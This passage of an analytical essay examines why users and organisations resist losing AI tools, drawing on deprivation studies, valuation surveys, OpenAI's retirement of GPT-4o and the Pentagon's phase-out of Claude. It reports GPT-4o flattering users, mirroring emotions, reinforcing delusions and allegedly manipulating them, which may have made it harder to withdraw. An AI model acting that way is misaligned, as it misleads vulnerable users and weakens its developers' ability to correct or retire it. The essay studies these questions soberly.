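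On the tasks that remained, returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, though both estimates were compatible with a small slowdown. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger, because developers held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most.

One developer compared working the old way to walking across a city after becoming "more used to taking an Uber", which closely fits the idea of a shifted reference point. Another admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. That developer had a simpler reason to refuse, since working by hand would take 18 more hours.

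METR puts the refusals down mainly to developers expecting a bigger speed-up than before, and partly to its own decision to cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. A little arithmetic shows that these two causes could be enough. Take a developer who values an hour of her time at $100 and has a task that takes 2 hours with AI and T hours without it. If she enters the task in the study and draws the AI condition, she is $100 better off than if she had done it on her own. If she has to work by hand, she earns $50T but spends T − 2 extra hours, which leaves her with

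50T − 100(T − 2) = 200 − 50T dollars

When T is 20, that is a loss of $800. The two outcomes are equally likely, so entering the task loses her $350 on average. She therefore leaves it out even if her λ is 1. At the old rate of $150 an hour, she would gain $300 in one case and $1,200 in the other, so she would enter it.

Loss aversion would change her decision only for a narrow range of tasks. Without it, she enters any task that takes two hours with AI and up to 6 hours by hand. With λ = 2, the limit falls to 5 hours. Only tasks that take between 5 and 6 hours by hand could show whether she was loss-averse, and METR did not set out to find them. To isolate loss aversion, METR would have needed to test whether a second group of developers, who expected the same speed-up but were not yet used to it, asked for less money to work by hand.

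The refusals are still good evidence that many of these developers now plan their work around AI. They also show that people respond to the speed-up they expect, which can differ from the one they get. As Wu and colleagues note, the developers in METR's first study believed that AI was making them faster while it was slowing them down. A firm that withdraws an AI tool may face resistance from staff who overestimate how much it helps them.

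### Days without AI

The developers in METR's study could avoid the tasks they dreaded. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea, mostly students, to give up language models altogether for four working days and keep a diary. One compared this to living without a dishwasher or a robot vacuum cleaner, another to having no car, and others to losing Google or Microsoft Word. People talk this way about things they regard as ordinary, so these users' reference point does seem to have moved.

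The participants often underestimated how long a task would take by hand. They had apparently stopped noticing how much time the AI saved them, as the first link predicts. Some put work off until the study was over. One student said she would not have joined if she'd had a coding assignment that week. The same kind of selection spoiled METR's data.

Other people's habits also shaped what the participants saw as normal. A graduate student who used to see AI help as cheating now thought that people who went without it were the only ones losing out. If all of someone's colleagues use AI, losing it puts that person at a disadvantage whether or not they have adapted to it psychologically.

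The four days had some benefits for participants, who understood their work better when they had to build the reasoning themselves and felt more strongly that the results were their own. Typical users would probably have minded the four days less, because Oh and colleagues chose people who scored as dependent on language models.

Evidence from real outages is skewed in a similar way. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption*, a working paper on Reddit discussions of the worldwide ChatGPT outage in December 2024, describes emotional attachment as well as practical reliance, but people who hardly noticed the outage had little reason to post about it.

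A much larger experiment found less disruption. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used a browser extension to block 36 AI sites. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely and saw more people in person. The time they spent working did not change significantly, though they may have got more or less done in that time.

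Of the 306 people assigned to the two-week break, 214 (70%) kept to the rules and completed the final survey. A bonus of $80 was enough to get them to complete the break. Since Zhao and colleagues recruited only people willing to stop for $40 a week, the most attached users were probably missing from this study too.

Zhao and colleagues found that loneliness fell more among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer, but the fall did not depend on how much time they spent with AI each day. They suggest that AI may become more embedded in people's routines over the years. That would fit a slowly moving reference point, although the experiment measured loneliness, not how much people missed the AI.

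*AI and jobs* (2025) reviews a study by Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), which followed 36,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub through Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in April 2023. Experienced developers slowed down a little on simple tasks such as debugging but were otherwise about as productive as before, and less experienced ones produced more and better work. However, ChatGPT had been public for only about five months and could not carry out a long programming task alone, so a ban on today's agents could well turn out differently.

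### The price of giving it up

Economists have tried to put a figure on what AI access is worth to its users. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a sum of money. Each person saw one randomly chosen amount between $1 and $500. The researchers then fitted a curve to the answers, which can be written as

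share who accept p dollars = 1 / (1 + (m/p)^β)

where m is the median willingness to accept, the sum at which half of users would agree, and β sets how quickly acceptance rises with the offer.

In March 2026, the median payment users would accept to give up AI for a month was $11.48, and the mean was $124.50. The mean is much higher because a minority of users value AI very highly, and 12% refused even $500. A firm or government that withdrew access would therefore meet strong resistance from relatively few people, a pattern much like the one in the estimates of λ.

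The median had risen from $0.52 in a small survey in December 2024 to $3.39 in July 2025 (the paper also gives the July figure as $2.27). Growing attachment could explain the rise, but the models also improved greatly over the same period, which could explain it too. The median was $36.90 higher for regular users than for infrequent users. Using AI may create attachment, or people who benefit more from AI may use it more.

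A later update, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, reports that individual valuations then fell slightly between March and July 2026, as existing users had four more months to get used to AI. Newcomers may have lowered the average, so the fall doesn't refute the argument, but it shows that valuations need not rise steadily as people gain experience.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured only willingness to accept, because their respondents already had access to AI. Without a matching measure of willingness to pay, their figures cannot show an endowment effect.

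The nearest figures on willingness to pay come from *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), which reports what people said they would pay each month for AI agents in different areas of life. The median was $8.99 for help at work, $5 for areas such as personal finance and household management, and $2 for emotional support. Dividing $11.48 by $8.99 would not give λ, because the $11.48 compensates people for losing every AI tool they have, while the $8.99 pays for an additional agent in a single area. No published study appears to have measured both prices for the same AI service.

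Hypothetical answers may also understate how much money people would require to give up AI, because it is easier to agree to this in a survey than to do it. Of the 7,900 ChatGPT users whom Zhao and colleagues screened, 2,895 were willing to stop using AI for $40 a week, or about $170 a month. If all 7,900 answered that question, which is unclear from the paper, only 37% accepted a sum about fifteen times the median in the national survey. Some of the others may have declined because they disliked the blocking software and the frequent questionnaires.

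A survey by the software company Atlassian suggests that workers may be attached to AI beyond its usefulness. According to Allwork.Space's *Workers fear AI's impact on society* (2026), half of the AI users surveyed would oppose losing AI at work, but only 19% said it would be difficult to maintain their performance without it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 31% would oppose the loss without expecting their performance to suffer much. Loss aversion would produce this pattern, but so would a sensible dislike of tedious work, since someone can perform just as well without AI and enjoy the work less. Atlassian also sells AI features, so it has an interest in showing that workers want them.

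### Letting the agent do more

The evidence so far concerns AI help as a whole. For permissions, the best behavioural data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed records of Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, when the agent still asked for approval by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those who had reached 750 sessions.

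Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between a user's instruction and the agent's next stop. Anthropic takes the increase as a sign that experienced users still monitor the agent and step in when it matters. Part of it may occur simply because users who have turned approval prompts off can no longer object by declining one and have to interrupt instead.

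These figures show that people delegate more as they gain experience, but not that they would object to delegating less. Nobody asked the users to go back to approving each step. Anthropic points out that some may have wanted automatic approval from the start and taken a while to change the setting. People who disliked working with the agent are also less likely to have reached 750 sessions, so the experienced group may have been keener on autonomy all along.

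Users also had good reasons to trust the agent more. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. A person who delegates more because the agent has improved could just as readily delegate less after learning of a flaw. A better test would count how many users who had turned on automatic approval turned it off after a security warning, and compare how quickly long-standing and recent users did so.

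Even the experienced users did not run most of their sessions on full automatic approval. Developers also vary in how much autonomy they give agents. When Wu and colleagues asked them about this for 11 kinds of work, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their answers, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2.1%. A firm that restored approval for everyone would therefore change little for some staff and a great deal for others.

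### Wanting to stay in control

People do not always want autonomous AI, even when it would serve them better. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), Zhu, Thain and colleagues had 243 people play three bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips whose value to each player was private. The same AI model helped in a different role in each game. As an Advisor it suggested moves, as a Coach it commented on moves the player had drafted, and as a Delegate it could act for the player. Of the participants, 44% liked the Advisor best and only 19% the Delegate. Yet groups earned significantly more only with the Delegate, because players using the other two kept changing or ignoring the model's better proposals.

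The participants had no habit of delegating in this game, so their answers show where people may start before they adapt. If their reference point is being in charge, loss aversion makes them slow to give AI autonomy, and it could later make them slow to take that autonomy back.

Experienced users also want to keep some kinds of control. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked 448 developers at Microsoft where they did and did not want AI in their work over the next one to three years, and classified 1,535 answers by the most autonomy the developer would allow. In 74% of the answers, AI could at most produce work that took effect only after the developer approved it. In another 10%, AI could go ahead unless the developer vetoed it, and in 16% the developer accepted full automation.

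Responsibility and pride were major reasons. Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work, and one explained that approving code "puts my name on it". Those who identified more with a task were less willing to let AI make the decisions. Demanding tasks made developers more willing to let it decide. Developers with more AI experience also accepted more autonomy, as in Anthropic's data, but this may be partly because people who like AI tend to use it more.

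AI has also not become the only normal way to work in most offices. In a survey of 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries, more than 54% of workers had bypassed their company's AI tools in the previous 30 days and done the work by hand (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026). People who regularly choose to work without AI should find it easier to give up.

Most developers at Microsoft, a company enthusiastic about AI, still expected to approve the AI's work, which seems to count against the second link. But approving finished code is different from approving each command an agent runs along the way, and developers tend to check the code more closely than the commands. Wu and colleagues asked about both. Just over half of their developers carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, yet 61% of these careful reviewers often approved at least one type of agent action without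 looking closely. Among the other developers the figure was 67%, a difference small enough to be chance.

Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to often approve some type of action without close review (70%, compared with 43% of those who had not). The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This fits the idea that people get used to a risk they live with, but some developers may have discovered the problems themselves because they approved actions carelessly.

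If a team approves an AI's requests without reading them, the AI can already act alone in practice, whatever the settings are. A manager who switched the approval prompts back on might meet little resistance, because approving without reading takes seconds, but the team would be hardly any safer. The developers would feel the full loss of time only if the manager also made them read what they approved.

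## What happened when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, twice?

The developers and students in those studies had agreed to go without AI for a while. But in August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for more than a year, without asking users. They protested, and the company gave it back to paying customers within days. Six months later, OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT for good. Users protested again, but the company didn't bring it back.

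OpenAI withdrew a model rather than AI autonomy. GPT-4o in ChatGPT mostly wrote replies for a person to read, and its replacements could do the same work and more. The episode is mainly useful as evidence of how a company behaves when users object to a withdrawal.

### From default model to retirement

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. According to Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, it was ChatGPT's default for 451 days, longer than any other model since the original ChatGPT model.

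OpenAI first withdrew a version of GPT-4o in April 2025. An update on 25 April had made the model too ready to agree with users, and OpenAI restored the earlier version four days later, according to its *Model Release Notes*. In June it did the same with a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after release, because automated monitoring had found a rise in flagged content. Both times, users had had only a few days to get used to the new version, and they returned to one they already knew.

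On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and began removing GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT. Old conversations opened in GPT-5 or one of its variants. Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that users had no transition period. Some complained of broken workflows, while others wrote as if someone had died. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression.

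Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave way the next day and promised to bring the model back for Plus subscribers. On 12 August he announced that all paying users could choose it again, and that OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" if it ever removed the model. Platformer reports that he also called the sudden removal a mistake. Free users did not get GPT-4o back.

In September OpenAI began sending some sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model, regardless of which model the user had picked. It had announced the plan on 2 September, and Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on 27 September that the switch could happen mid-chat. Subscribers who had fought for GPT-4o sometimes got another model's replies under GPT-4o's name. They started a new petition, but OpenAI kept switching models.

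On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it kept to its decision. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep using the model until 3 April inside Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose. Programmers could still use most versions of GPT-4o through the API, which lets other software call a model. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people who used the API to set up their own substitutes.

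The campaign continued after OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reports that more than thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's offices on 28 February, with hundreds of paper cranes. By 11 October, 23,930 people had signed the main petition, which dates from April 2025. Some campaigners had by then reduced their demands, asking OpenAI to publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or at least to promise not to delete them. A petition for the weights had drawn only 472 signatures.

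### What the protesters objected to

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, written by only 381 accounts during the first nine days of protest. About 13% of the posts described dependence on GPT-4o for work or other practical purposes, 27% described emotional attachment, and 6% described both. Nearly 60% fitted none of the study's ten categories.

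Some of the practical complaints came from users who had learned the model's quirks, tuned their prompts to it and built routines around its output. One person who used it as a partner in a creative business called its loss without notice a huge blow. Losing the benefit of that work would be a setback even for someone with no loss aversion.

Lai also examined when complaints turned into claims about rights. A program searched each post for language about losing a choice, graded by strength, and for language about rights, consent and having a say. Of the 31 posts with the most coercive wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", 51.6% also made a rights-based protest, compared with about 15% of the others. Language of grief and betrayal did not become more common in the same way. The pattern fits reactance, but the 51.6% represents only 16 posts, and sampling error alone means the true figure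 could be from about a third to two thirds. The two kinds of language also overlap in subject, since a person who complains of being forced is already talking about choice.

Wu's larger study covers 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Activity first peaked in August, then rose quickly after the January announcement and was highest around the retirement in February. The larger wave of posts therefore failed to reverse the withdrawal, though a few thousand frequent posters can produce a lot of posts.

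Wu used GPT-4o mini to sort the posts. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, and 31% cited the way it talked. Another 29% appealed to users' rights, and 28% argued that no other model could adequately replace it. A post could count towards two reasons. Only 11% mentioned personal help or a shared history of work, although these are the benefits one would most expect to build up with use.

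In the 27,560 posts that contained a demand, users more often wanted OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility (46%) than wanted access to the model (42%). They asked for compensation or another specific remedy in only about 1%. Much of the anger was evidently about how OpenAI had behaved. A company could avoid some of that anger by handling a withdrawal better, even if its users were just as attached to the model.

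Only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives. Lai, who also found few stories of people moving elsewhere, suggests that many users saw their companion as inseparable from OpenAI's system, so that moving it to another company made no sense to them. But the hashtag probably explains part of the result, because someone who had switched to another chatbot and liked it had little reason to keep posting under #keep4o.

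The exact percentages are provisional. To check the sorting of posts by reason, Wu compared how five AI models and one person sorted 200 posts. They agreed fairly well on the main categories but less well on combinations of them. The demands and topics have not yet had the same check. Neither study can measure loss aversion, because people explain why they value something and can't be expected to report that they value it more because they already have it.

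*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August and found expressions of attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Naito attributes the gap to a Japanese tendency to define oneself through relationships. Differences in online style could produce a similar gap, since nearly a third of the English posts were jokes, memes or otherwise hard to classify. More than 90% of the posts came from X, so the study mostly compares two groups of X users rather than two countries.

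### Did the newer models lose their empathy?

Many campaigners described GPT-4o's successors as cold. If they were right, part of the resistance was a response to a worse product. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, wrote 14 emotionally difficult conversations, each with ten fixed user messages, and ran each conversation five times on each of three models, GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. An automated judge scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

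GPT-4o averaged 8.73 for empathy, o4-mini 8.80 and GPT-5-mini 8.83, differences small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at detecting a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but worse at avoiding harmful advice and staying within its competence (9.28 against 9.70). In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's score for crisis detection fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

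This is weak evidence that users imagined the change. GPT-5-mini is a smaller version of GPT-5, and subscribers who lost GPT-4o in February moved to a different model. Michael Keeman's company makes the scoring tool, and no human experts checked its ratings. All the empathy scores were close to the maximum, which left little room for a difference to appear. A fixed script can't reproduce months of shared conversation, and two replies can be equally empathetic while one sounds warmer. OpenAI accepted that some subscribers preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

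The crisis-detection scores may help explain why users and a safety team might judge the same withdrawal so differently. A regular user notices a change of tone in every chat. Better crisis detection matters in only a few conversations, and a person in crisis is badly placed to notice whether the model has understood the danger. In the coding-agent example, loss aversion made people cling to a permission only if they felt the lost convenience more keenly than the danger. Similarly, ChatGPT's users seem to have felt the loss of GPT-4o more keenly than its danger.

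### What "0.1% of users" means

In its January announcement, OpenAI wrote that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but it did not say how many people that was. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates about 100,000, based on 100 million daily users. Because the percentage is daily, it should not be applied to the 700 million people who used ChatGPT each week in August 2025, which would give 700,000.

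More people were affected than the daily total shows, because few of them would have used the model every day. If the typical GPT-4o user chose it one day in three, 100,000 users a day would mean about 300,000 people. Even if all 6,270 accounts in Wu's study belonged to people who used GPT-4o daily, they would make up only about 6% of 100,000.

The published 0.1% is also a share of all users, including the many who could not choose GPT-4o. Free users had been unable to select it since August, as campaigners pointed out in their February petition. If one daily user in twenty paid for ChatGPT, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could have chosen the model. The other 98% of paying users would still have chosen something else on a given day.

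Some of those paying users might have chosen GPT-4o if doing so had taken no extra effort. According to the same petition, ChatGPT kept switching people to GPT-5 automatically, and they had to change back by hand. The rerouting of emotional conversations also made GPT-4o less useful to the people who liked it most. OpenAI's figure measures demand for a model that had become harder to use, so it can't show how many would have chosen the original on equal terms.

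Samuelson and Zeckhauser's rule for status quo bias gives a rough estimate of the default's effect. If an option keeps about 83% of its support when something else is the status quo, then 2% choosing GPT-4o implies that about 2.4% would have chosen it with no default, so the default would have put off few of its supporters. But the rule comes from questionnaires in which people chose once. A default that keeps returning could have a larger effect, because users must switch away from it each time. If 5% of the remaining GPT-4o users gave up switching back each week, only about 26% would still be switching back after six months.

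Before August 2025 GPT-4o was the default, and Willison points out that many people had stayed with it for that reason alone and had never tried OpenAI's stronger models. After August the same inertia kept them on its successors. Their reference point probably moved too. At the monthly rate assumed in the coding-agent example, six months would take them about three-quarters of the way to treating the new model as normal. By February most users had nothing to lose from GPT-4o's retirement, and status quo bias favoured the newer models.

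OpenAI ended up withdrawing the model in two stages, first as the default and then as an option. In August it had tried to do both on the same day, but had to restore the option.

### Why protest worked in August and failed in February

The simplest explanation is that far fewer people were affected the second time. In August OpenAI took away the model that most people were using, whereas few people still chose the one it took away in February. If all of the estimated 100,000 daily users had paid $20 a month and cancelled in protest, OpenAI would have lost $24 million a year. Many would have stayed, so that is an upper limit for this group, and it is a small sum for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

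The number of people affected can't be the whole explanation, because in August OpenAI restored GPT-4o only to paying users. Free users were a much larger group and had lost the same model, but they had no subscriptions to cancel. Users' displeasure changed OpenAI's decision partly because it threatened revenue.

Keeping the model was also becoming more expensive. Old models take up computing capacity, and in August Altman had limited another one, GPT-4.5, to the most expensive individual plan because it needed so many chips. Legal risk also grew as families began suing OpenAI in August 2025. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, alleging that GPT-4o had manipulated users' emotions in long conversations, according to QbitAI. OpenAI explained the retirement by pointing to low usage and improvements in the newer models. It did not mention the lawsuits or safety, so we can only guess how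 much the lawsuits mattered.

Better substitutes probably helped. In August users had to move to GPT-5 on the day it came out. By February they had GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had adjusted in response to the first protest, and they could set its warmth and enthusiasm. These changes would have satisfied people who mainly wanted a friendlier tone, but they could do little for those who believed their companion existed only in GPT-4o. Some of the remaining users had presumably stayed with GPT-4o because they had tried the newer models and disliked them.

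Advance notice seems to matter less than Altman's apology suggested. Fifteen days was better than none, but it was hardly the "plenty of notice" he had promised, and the announcement set off more protest than the surprise removal had. The fixed date gave campaigners something to organise against. The reaction also fits Kőszegi and Rabin's model, in which users who have long assumed that an AI model will stay still feel a loss if they hear the news shortly beforehand. Paying users had some reason to expect an end, because Altman had told them in August that OpenAI would watch usage before deciding how long to keep GPT-4o, but many evidently hoped it would stay.

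The September rerouting also suggests that advance notice was not the main explanation. Many users discovered it only when their chats changed, and OpenAI kept it despite their protests. The company may have been more willing to do so because, unlike the August removal, the rerouting had a stated safety purpose and affected only certain conversations. But too much changed between August and February for two removals and one rerouting to show which difference decided the outcome.

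### How OpenAI has retired models since

OpenAI has continued to remove models from ChatGPT, usually with more warning. On 11 March 2026 it removed GPT-5.1, released only the previous November, and automatically moved existing conversations to newer models. The release notes don't mention a notice period for that removal. OpenAI announced the removal dates for GPT-4.5 and o3 in advance, and gave o3's users three times as much notice as GPT-4.5's.

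| Withdrawal | Announced | Takes effect | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, first removal | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | None |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, retirement | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 in ChatGPT | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |
| GPT-4o in the API | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 days |
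| ChatGPT's older voice modes | 10 November 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 31 days |

OpenAI still gives uneven notice before withdrawing models. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out that OpenAI's policy promises at least six months' notice for generally available API models, but GPT-4o's remaining API users are getting about three. OpenAI gave GPT-5.1's API users the full six months, from 1 October 2026 to 1 April 2027. The January shutdown will also end the home-made versions of GPT-4o that depend on the API.

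Users now also object to losing features that are less like a companion. *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026) is a petition against the December retirement of the older voice modes. Its supporters cite work, education and accessibility as reasons to keep the old interface alongside the new one. They may simply find the older modes better for those purposes, in which case their objection would be reasonable and need not involve any bias.

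### Can a pleasing model create its own defenders?

VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports that an OpenAI researcher considered GPT-4o unsafe because it flattered users, mirrored their emotions and reinforced delusions. He argued that the campaign to save the model was evidence of the problem, because users resisted its retirement after it had become so good at pleasing them.

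The process he feared could happen even if the model had no wish to survive. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers. If people rate flattering answers highly, training makes the model more flattering, and its users may grow fonder of it. When a safety problem appears, those users campaign to keep the model. Companies might then find the most agreeable models the hardest to withdraw, whatever their faults. Naito similarly concludes that attachment shortens the time in which companies and regulators can still change a system easily.

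The strongest evidence against this fear is that OpenAI did retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, on the date it had set and despite the largest wave of protest. Naito's posts come from the first two days after the first removal, which is too early to show that the company had lost its chance to act. The model's defenders won only a delay, in which paying users kept it for another six months, along with the weaknesses that worried its critics.

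The fact that people defend a model is also poor evidence that it is harmful. People defend useful tools as well as flattering ones, and some of GPT-4o's users had built their work around it. Many posts objected to the lack of choice or explanation, and users could reasonably make the same complaints about losing a blunt and unhelpful model. In Wu's study, about 13% of the posts with a demand objected to portrayals of GPT-4o's users as addicted, deluded or fake. If a company treats every objection to a withdrawal as a symptom of the model's influence, it can't learn from users when the replacement is worse.

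The worry is more convincing for OpenAI's later models. The company wrote that feedback from GPT-4o's supporters "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality and the controls for warmth. A model can be warm without flattering people, and OpenAI had reported less unhealthy emotional reliance with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o. Still, the supporters persuaded the company to give later models more of what they had liked in GPT-4o, and that influence may last longer than the six months they gained for GPT-4o itself.

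## What happens when an organisation has to give up an AI system?

In early 2026, Pentagon staff were ordered by their superiors to stop using Claude, Anthropic's AI model. They couldn't threaten to cancel, as OpenAI's paying customers could when the company took GPT-4o away. Many objected and some were slow to comply, but by October they had reportedly moved to other models. The case shows that a withdrawal can go ahead over users' objections when the people who decide on it are not the ones who depend on the system.

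### How the military came to rely on Claude

The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024, according to an appeals court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Claude was the first AI model cleared for classified military networks, and in July 2025 Anthropic announced a $200 million defence contract. Pentagon staff used Claude to search and summarise large amounts of information, and many wrote software with Claude Code. Claude also ran inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting.

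Claude had little autonomy in this work. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, describes its role as closer to a chatbot's than an agent's. It had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. The Pentagon withdrew a supplier's AI assistance, so the case is only indirect evidence about withdrawing an AI's permission to act alone.

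Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over what the military could do with Claude. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and argued that a vendor should not be able to restrict a critical military capability. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the exceptions covered broad areas of use and would not affect operational decisions.

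On 27 February 2026 the Trump administration ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). It gave the military six months to phase the technology out. On 3 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply-chain risk, which extended the ban to contractors' military work.

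The courts disagreed about whether this was legal. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic and denied it due process (*Anthropic v. DOW summary judgment order* (2026)). But in September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under another statute. That designation had stayed in force in the meantime, so the phase-out continued.

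The Pentagon was withdrawing Claude because it wanted fewer limits on how it could use AI, whereas a safety withdrawal would impose more. But it also saw a danger in the system. According to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority in Washington accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and make an important operation fail. The more the military relied on Claude, the worse such a failure would be. Dependence therefore made the withdrawal harder but also, from the Pentagon's point of view, more urgent. The argument about attachment accounts for only the first effect.

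### What the staff objected to

In March, Reuters spoke to Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors who were reluctant to give up Claude. Its report, carried by Air Force Times, contains several quite different complaints, most of which would make sense to someone who had never used the model.

Some people thought Claude was better. One IT contractor called it the best model and said xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. If that was right, the military was giving up a better model, and someone new to both would also have picked Claude. But the reporters had no blind comparison to check the claim against, and people tend to get better answers from a model they know well.

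Another worry was that any replacement had to pass a security review before it could run on a classified network. Joe Saunders, head of the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. Even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months, according to Kahn.

The staff had also built many tools on top of the model. Maven used prompts and workflows made with Claude Code, and one person familiar with the platform expected Palantir to have to rebuild parts of it. Developers stood to lose agents they had created to search large collections of data. In some offices people were already querying data by hand in Excel, which is slower regardless of how they feel about the change.

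Each model makes its own kinds of mistake, and regular users of Claude had learned which of its answers needed a second look. Kahn worried that after the switch they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes and miss the new model's. A withdrawal can therefore create a temporary danger, and the most experienced users may be most at risk because they have the most to unlearn. Nobody has published error rates from before and after the move, so we don't know whether this happened.

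A few of the remarks could reflect bias. The contractor said that the Pentagon's IT staff hated the order because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". They could not recover that effort by keeping Claude, so it was a reason to keep Claude only to the extent that they would have to win the operators over again for the next model. Similarly, a developer who loses an agent loses its future usefulness, but the weeks spent building it should not affect the decision whether to keep it. People rarely separate future usefulness from past effort when they complain, and readers can't separate them from a newspaper interview.

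Some of the anger was probably about being overruled in a political quarrel. One official called the shift wasteful but said staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". Another senior official sympathised with the developers who had lost Claude Code and added that they should not have relied on a single tool.

### Was the delay a sign of bias?

The clearest resistance in the Reuters report was delay. A Pentagon technologist said that some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors were debating whether to switch quickly to another supplier or to remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly.

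An unbiased official could easily have chosen to wait too. Suppose moving an agency off Claude takes 1,000 hours of staff time if it starts now, or 1,300 if it waits and has to rush. If p is the chance of a settlement that makes the move unnecessary, waiting uses (1 − p) × 1,300 hours of staff time on average, which is less than 1,000 when p is above about 23%.

A settlement looked possible. The California court found that immediately after acting against Anthropic, the Pentagon kept pursuing a contract and told the company that the two sides were very close. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, declared in early March that the talks were dead, but the administration kept sending mixed signals. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reports that as late as September the commerce secretary said "We trust Anthropic",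 and Michael replied the next day that the company was still a designated risk.

Building new workflows on a model that is due to be removed can also be sensible. A workflow that takes 20 hours to build and saves five hours a week makes up that time in a month, and the staff had six months. But each new workflow gave the Pentagon one more thing to replace. The calculation for the agency also leaves out whatever the government gained by removing Claude early, which was the purpose of the order. In both cases, the person who delays keeps the benefit, while someone else bears the consequences of a slower withdrawal. If Claude had been dangerous, such delays would have kept it running even if nobody was loss-averse.

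The hope of a settlement may also have strengthened attachment. If reference points follow expectations, as Kőszegi and Rabin argue, staff who thought Claude would probably return had little reason to start treating its absence as normal. Practical people kept their old workflows ready because of the same hope. An order everyone believed was final would have removed both reasons to wait.

The Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to remove all Anthropic products by 1 September, a deadline earlier than the Pentagon's own, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026).

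### How long the replacement took

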